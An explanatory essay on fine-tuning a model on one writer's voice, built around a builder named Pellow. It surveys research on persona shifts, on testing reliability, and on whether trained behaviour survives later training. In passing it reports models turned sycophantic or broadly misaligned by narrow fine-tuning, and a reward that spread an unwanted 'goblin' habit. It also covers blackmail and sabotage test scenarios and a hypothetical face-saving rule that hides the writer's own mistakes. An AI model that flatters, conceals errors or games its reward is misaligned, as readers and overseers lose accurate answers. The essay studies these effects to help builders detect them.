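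According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, showed that the vectors predict and control the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. Damage alone does not easily explain this, because there is no obvious reason it would push a model along the direction for a particular trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from an early stage of pre-training still steer the finished model. *Personality Vector* (2025) found that a model's internal activity was very similar whether a personality came from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Both results suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out characters that the model could already play.

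Different training data may bring out different characters, though. *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, a short follow-up by megasilverfist, reports that the direction for the sweary model differs from those of other misaligned models.

None of this shows that an ordinary person's prose carries much evidence about their character. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) comes closest to testing that. Cho and Cheong represented each person by 128 numbers, adjusted so that a small Qwen model with fixed weights assigned higher probability to that person's posts. Given those numbers instead of a written prompt, the model answered interview questions, such as what it does in the first ten minutes of a party where it knows one person. A program trained on real people's posts then predicted the person's personality type from the answers.

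The program scored 0.782 on the Myers-Briggs types, a popular but scientifically weak system. The score is the chance that the program ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.468 with another person's numbers and 0.556 with none. A person's writing therefore carried some information about them into answers on new subjects.

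Cho and Cheong found only a weak signal for the Big Five, which psychologists take more seriously, with every method they tried. In one dataset, the best correlation for their own method was 0.204, which explains about 4% of the variation. They add that the program may partly respond to topic or vocabulary, and that detecting signs of a trait in a text doesn't mean the model has the trait. They also didn't test honesty. The study supports the idea that voice and apparent personality are related, but only loosely.

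### Which results apply to a personal style set?

The experiments differ a good deal in how closely their data resemble Pellow's.

| Training data | What changed | Resemblance to Pellow's set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies made warm | More errors, more agreement with false beliefs | Close, if the voice reassures people |
| The same replies made cold | Little change, some improvement | Close, for a plain and terse voice |
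| Natural text written by people | No broad misalignment in most cases | Close to her back issues |
| Paraphrases by a model told to love an animal | A preference for the animal, in some cases | Close in method, but the prompt was nothing like a style guide |
| Factual answers with swearing added | Rudeness and a few malicious answers | Close in method, extreme in style |
| Unpopular tastes typical of misaligned models | Some broad misalignment | Distant |
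| Unsafe advice or insecure code | Strong broad misalignment | Very distant |

Only the warmth experiment found a clear loss of accuracy from a style that people might want. The sets of rewritten replies were several times larger than Pellow's 300 sentences, though not necessarily larger than her expanded set. None of these experiments trained a model on one ordinary writer's prose and then checked whether the model still told readers the truth.

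They also leave out confidence, the feature of Pellow's voice that worries her most. The cold replies were direct, but they were rewrites of answers a chatbot had already given, so the model was about as likely to have the facts as before. Pellow's confidence comes from things she has seen, which the model has no information about. Her training requests therefore need to include the notes behind each sentence, and some of the replies should say "I haven't seen the wall."

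## What can a builder guarantee about the finished model?

Suppose Pellow trains a model on such replies and puts it on her website, where readers can ask about their own houses. She wants to post a notice saying what it can be relied on to do, and her draft makes these claims:

- It never writes a sentence of more than 25 words.
- It rarely agrees with a reader who is wrong about damp.
- It gives the advice that Joan Pellow would give.

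A program can enforce the claim about sentence length, and testing can estimate how often the model agrees with mistaken readers. Nothing Pellow has done supports the claim about her advice, because that claim covers every question a reader might ask, including kinds that nobody has tested.

### What a program can enforce

If a program checks every reply and blocks any with a sentence over 25 words, no such sentence reaches a reader, however badly the model writes. Pellow has to decide what happens when the model keeps failing. If 30% of its replies break the limit and it gets five independent attempts, all five fail with probability 0.3⁵, or about once in 400 questions. To keep the guarantee, the program must then send nothing or a fixed apology, rather than the last attempt.

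The check also has to be impossible to skip. *Voices*, the set of style rules for the prose checker Vale, works with a plugin that checks each prose file Claude writes and sends alerts back to Claude. By default, the plugin sends only the alerts marked as errors, so Claude doesn't see violations of lower-rated rules. Returning an alert also doesn't block the text. To guarantee that every delivered reply has passed the check, Pellow would run Vale as a separate step and have a script withhold any reply that fails.

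The program must also measure what she thinks it measures. For example, a program that treats every full stop as the end of a sentence would split a long sentence at "approx." and pass both halves as short enough.

A program can also catch some factual errors by rejecting any newsletter draft that contains a number missing from Pellow's notes. But it would miss a number that is in the notes and misused in the draft. If the notes record that the roofer promised two days and stayed three weeks, "The roofer said three weeks" would pass.

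### What a sample of replies can show

No program reliably recognises agreement with a false belief, so Pellow has to test for it. She puts 300 questions to the model, each containing a mistake about damp, and it corrects the reader every time. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 300 clean replies is $(1-p)^{300}$. Cook, who blogs about mathematics, explains that the usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

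$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The shortcut is called the rule of three: after $n$ trials without a failure, the bound is about $3/n$, or 1% here. A model that fails 1% of the time would make about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 replies, yet it would pass Pellow's test about one time in 20. Her model may be much better than that, but 300 questions are too few to show it. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

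Stronger claims require many more test replies. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 this way takes about 300,000 replies without a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, and that measuring it by ordinary sampling takes too many runs to be practical.

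The same approach works for voice. If Pellow accepts 54 of 60 drafts from the model as hers, she would probably accept between about 80% and 95% of its drafts for similar requests.

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, the rule of three requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Pellow could easily violate independence by asking 30 questions ten times each. If all ten replies to a question tend to succeed or fail together, she has only 30 trials, and the bound is about 9.5%.

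The second condition is why the bound no longer applies when something changes. A failure rate is specific to a combination of model, prompt, settings and mix of questions. Suppose the model gives bad advice on 20% of questions about selling a house and on no others. If 1% of the test questions are about selling, its overall failure rate is 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of answering 300 questions without a failure. If an estate agent then links to the site and half the questions are about selling, the failure rate rises to 10%, although the model hasn't changed.

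Sampling settings can matter as much. Raising the temperature made stray non-English characters far more common in the output of Rosmine's fine-tuned models. Pellow can also invalidate the bound if she finds two failures, trains on corrections to them and reruns the same 300 questions. If the model then passes them all, that mainly shows she fixed those two failures, so she needs new questions.

An honest version of her notice would say something like, "In October, this model answered 300 questions chosen at random from readers' questions that contained a mistake about damp. It corrected the reader every time, and it probably gets fewer than 1% of such questions wrong." The notice should also give the versions of the model and prompt, and she should take it down when either changes.

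### Two rules that fit every graded sentence

Testing the model on more questions of the same kind wouldn't support the claim that it gives Pellow's advice. Her graded sentences fit several rules of conduct, and those rules lead to different advice in cases the sentences don't cover.

Imagine that all 300 sentences happen to be about builders, weather and broken boilers, and that none reports a mistake of her own. Two rules could then explain her labels. Both include everything in her style constitution, and they differ in one respect:

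- The candid rule tells readers whatever in the notes affects them, whoever it embarrasses.
- The face-saving rule does the same unless it embarrasses Pellow.

Last month she told readers to use gypsum plaster in a damp cellar, and this month her own cellar plaster fell off. The candid rule produces "I told you to use gypsum in the cellar. It is on the floor," while the face-saving rule leaves out her advice and produces "The cellar plaster is on the floor."

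| Text | Pellow's label | Candid rule | Face-saving rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boiler stopped on Tuesday. A man came on Friday and confirmed it." | Good | Good | Good |
| "The roofer said two days. He has his own mug now." | Good | Good | Good |
| "The roofer said two days. He has his own mug now, so you can guess how that went." | Nearly good | Nearly good | Nearly good |
| "The roofer said two days. The rafters were rotten. He has his own mug now." | Nearly good | Nearly good | Nearly good |
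| "The cellar plaster is on the floor." | None yet | Nearly good | Good |

Both versions of the cellar story are true and sound like her, but only the candid one warns the readers who took her advice. Another 3,000 sentences about roofers would fit both the candid rule and the face-saving rule. Grading a sentence about one of her own mistakes would eliminate the face-saving rule, but would still allow a rule of admitting cheap mistakes and hiding expensive ones. If the examples leave out ten circumstances, and a rule could go either way in each, then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rules fit everything she has graded.

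In such cases the model will probably fall back on the character its developer gave it. If it is candid about the plaster, that won't show it learned candour from Pellow.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) built this kind of ambiguity into a training set. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on mathematics questions with boxed final answers. The examples fit "box every answer" and "box mathematical answers" equally well. On other subjects, such as advice about gifts, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training reply also began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

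Stating the policy therefore helped a great deal, which is a reason for Pellow to include some training replies that explain why they admit a mistake. But a sentence stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why.

Measurements on other models help somewhat in predicting such results. Mukherjee and colleagues used the relation they had found between subjects to predict how a model left out of the calculation would behave outside its training subject. The predictions typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. In one exception, unsafe advice for one pair of subjects spread much less in an OLMo model than in the other four. The method also works only if someone has tested the other models on the new subject, so it can't cover a situation nobody has thought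 of.

Testing on a scale Pellow couldn't afford has the same limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the company's blackmail and sabotage scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues describe that result as "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

### Testing the model before and after training

Pellow can still find out whether her training changed the behaviour she cares about, but not from a high score for voice. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two models that each showed the intended behaviour 71% of the time. In ordinary chat, one responded normally and the other kept repeating itself.

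The builder should save the original model's answers before training, then give the trained model the same questions with the same prompt and settings.

| Test | What to run | What would worry her |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out writing | Reserved newsletters that she hasn't used for any earlier choice | No closer to her voice than before, or sentences copied from the training set |
| Factual accuracy | 200 questions about old houses with known answers | More wrong answers |
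| Agreement with false claims | The same questions with a reader's wrong answer added, some of them anxious or friendly | More agreement, especially with anxious readers |
| Refusals | 100 ordinary questions and 50 that the model ought to decline | More refusals of ordinary questions, or fewer of the others |
| Long conversations | 20 turns, scored near the start, middle and end | The voice fades, or the model gives way when a reader insists |
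| Requests to drop the voice | A polite request, a reader who smells gas, and some of the factual questions again in plain prose | A joke about the gas, or different facts in the plain version |

The tests for accuracy and agreement matter most, because training for warmth made models worse in both areas. The last test reverses the role-dropping tests in character training, since here the model should drop the voice while keeping its facts the same.

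A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the new style caused a change in the model, since any fine-tuning might have caused the same change. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 3 billion parameters a set of values and then trained them on 60,000 samples of educational text about chemistry. Scores for those values fell in every model, and the success rate of one set of attacks on their refusals rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry text brought the success rate back to about 2%.

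Pellow therefore needs a control, which is another copy of the model trained on neutral text. She can have a model rewrite every training reply as plain instructions, with the same facts and about the same length, and then train on the rewrites with the same settings. If $O$, $N$ and $S$ are the error rates of the original, neutral and style-trained models, the total change splits into two parts:

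$$S - O = (N - O) + (S - N)$$

The difference between the original model and the neutral one shows the effect of fine-tuning itself, and the difference between the neutral model and the style-trained one shows the effect of the style. For example, if the original model agrees with 10% of false claims, the neutral one with 14% and the style-trained one with 25%, fine-tuning accounts for 4 points and Pellow's style for 11. With 200 questions, the style's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. Training runs also vary, so two or three copies of each fine-tuned model would be better than one.

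If the original model writes the neutral text, training on it may change the model very little, which would make the style look worse by comparison. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained small models on reasoning written by another model, scores on a hard science test usually fell. Text rewritten by the model itself did less harm. The best control uses the same writer for both sets, as the warmth study did with its warm and cold replies. Neutral prose is also a style, so the comparison measures the difference between Pellow's voice and that of an instruction leaflet.

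OpenAI researchers used a stricter control in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They rewarded one model for traits such as honesty and caution in 5% of its training. They trained a second model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. Compared with a model given neither treatment, the first did significantly better on seven of ten representative tests and the second on none. The improvement therefore came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the conversations alone.

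Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the trained model looked better only because it refused more. Its refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when they looked only at questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Pellow should make the same comparison, because a model that answers every question about damp with "ask a surveyor" will never agree with a false claim.

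The builder should also read the answers marked wrong, because a model trained on newsletters might lose marks for the format of its answers without having lost any knowledge. After the chemistry training, the models in the study by Minder and colleagues could no longer answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, so the researchers had to change the scoring.

In long conversations, a trained voice may hold up better than a prompted one. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated public meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker remained. Average drift was 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning, though fine-tuning helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons. In a ten-turn classroom test in *EduPersona* (2025), models with LoRA adapters kept their personas even when the prompt describing them was no longer present.

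*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained a small model on each of 64 sets of six values, then put messages that contradicted those values into its conversations. Models whose values were similar to each other tended to resist these messages better (correlation 0.43). A model may therefore follow a short conduct section longer in an argument if the section's rules are similar rather than varied, but the relationship is loose.

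### Whether the behaviour survives later training

If Pellow trains the model again next year, perhaps to teach it about heat pumps, even that harmless training can undo earlier work. De la Fuente and Conmy tested two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained on a philosophy of impermanence. That training had made the model less likely to do harm for its own benefit. They then trained both versions on ordinary questions with the model's own answers. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of the improvement. The other, which had been trained on documents about the philosophy before any examples, had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

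General ability recovered during the same training, so anyone watching only the ability scores would have thought the model was improving. The model kept both its ability and the new behaviour when the researchers mixed in ordinary examples from the start, but it gradually lost the behaviour when they added those examples afterwards.

Behaviour from a model's early training seems harder to remove. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases what earlier fine-tuning taught, while behaviour learned in pre-training is far more robust. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the effects of adding texts about AI behaviour to pre-training lasted through further training on 1.9 million ordinary conversations. Pellow can't pre-train a model, so further fine-tuning could quickly erase what her adapter learned.

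Training a model on documents first doesn't always help either. The effect of Anthropic's constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but the tasks used in that stage were aimed at harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. When acting as an agent, it behaved no better on average than a model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. The documents were fictional scenarios, which may teach less than an explanation of principles.

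The strength of the later training affects how much the model forgets. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that fine-tuning runs that learned a new task about equally well could forget very different amounts. Low learning rates and small batches caused little forgetting. So Pellow should use similar settings when she trains the model on heat pumps, mix in her old examples and run the whole test plan again.

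Pellow might also be tempted to train next year's model on this year's drafts. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained them on their own output. With SFT, where every round started from the original model, the traits usually stayed level or faded. With DPO, where each round continued from the last and favoured the model's latest output, traits could grow extreme, and sentences became much shorter. This could badly distort a voice made of short sentences. Pellow can avoid most of the risk by starting each round from the original model.

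Later training can also spread a habit that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the reward for that personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, and the habit spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit, so the company added an instruction to its prompt.

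Pellow's model might start to overuse the roofer's mug. After each round of training, she should count how often mugs turn up in drafts unrelated to roofers.
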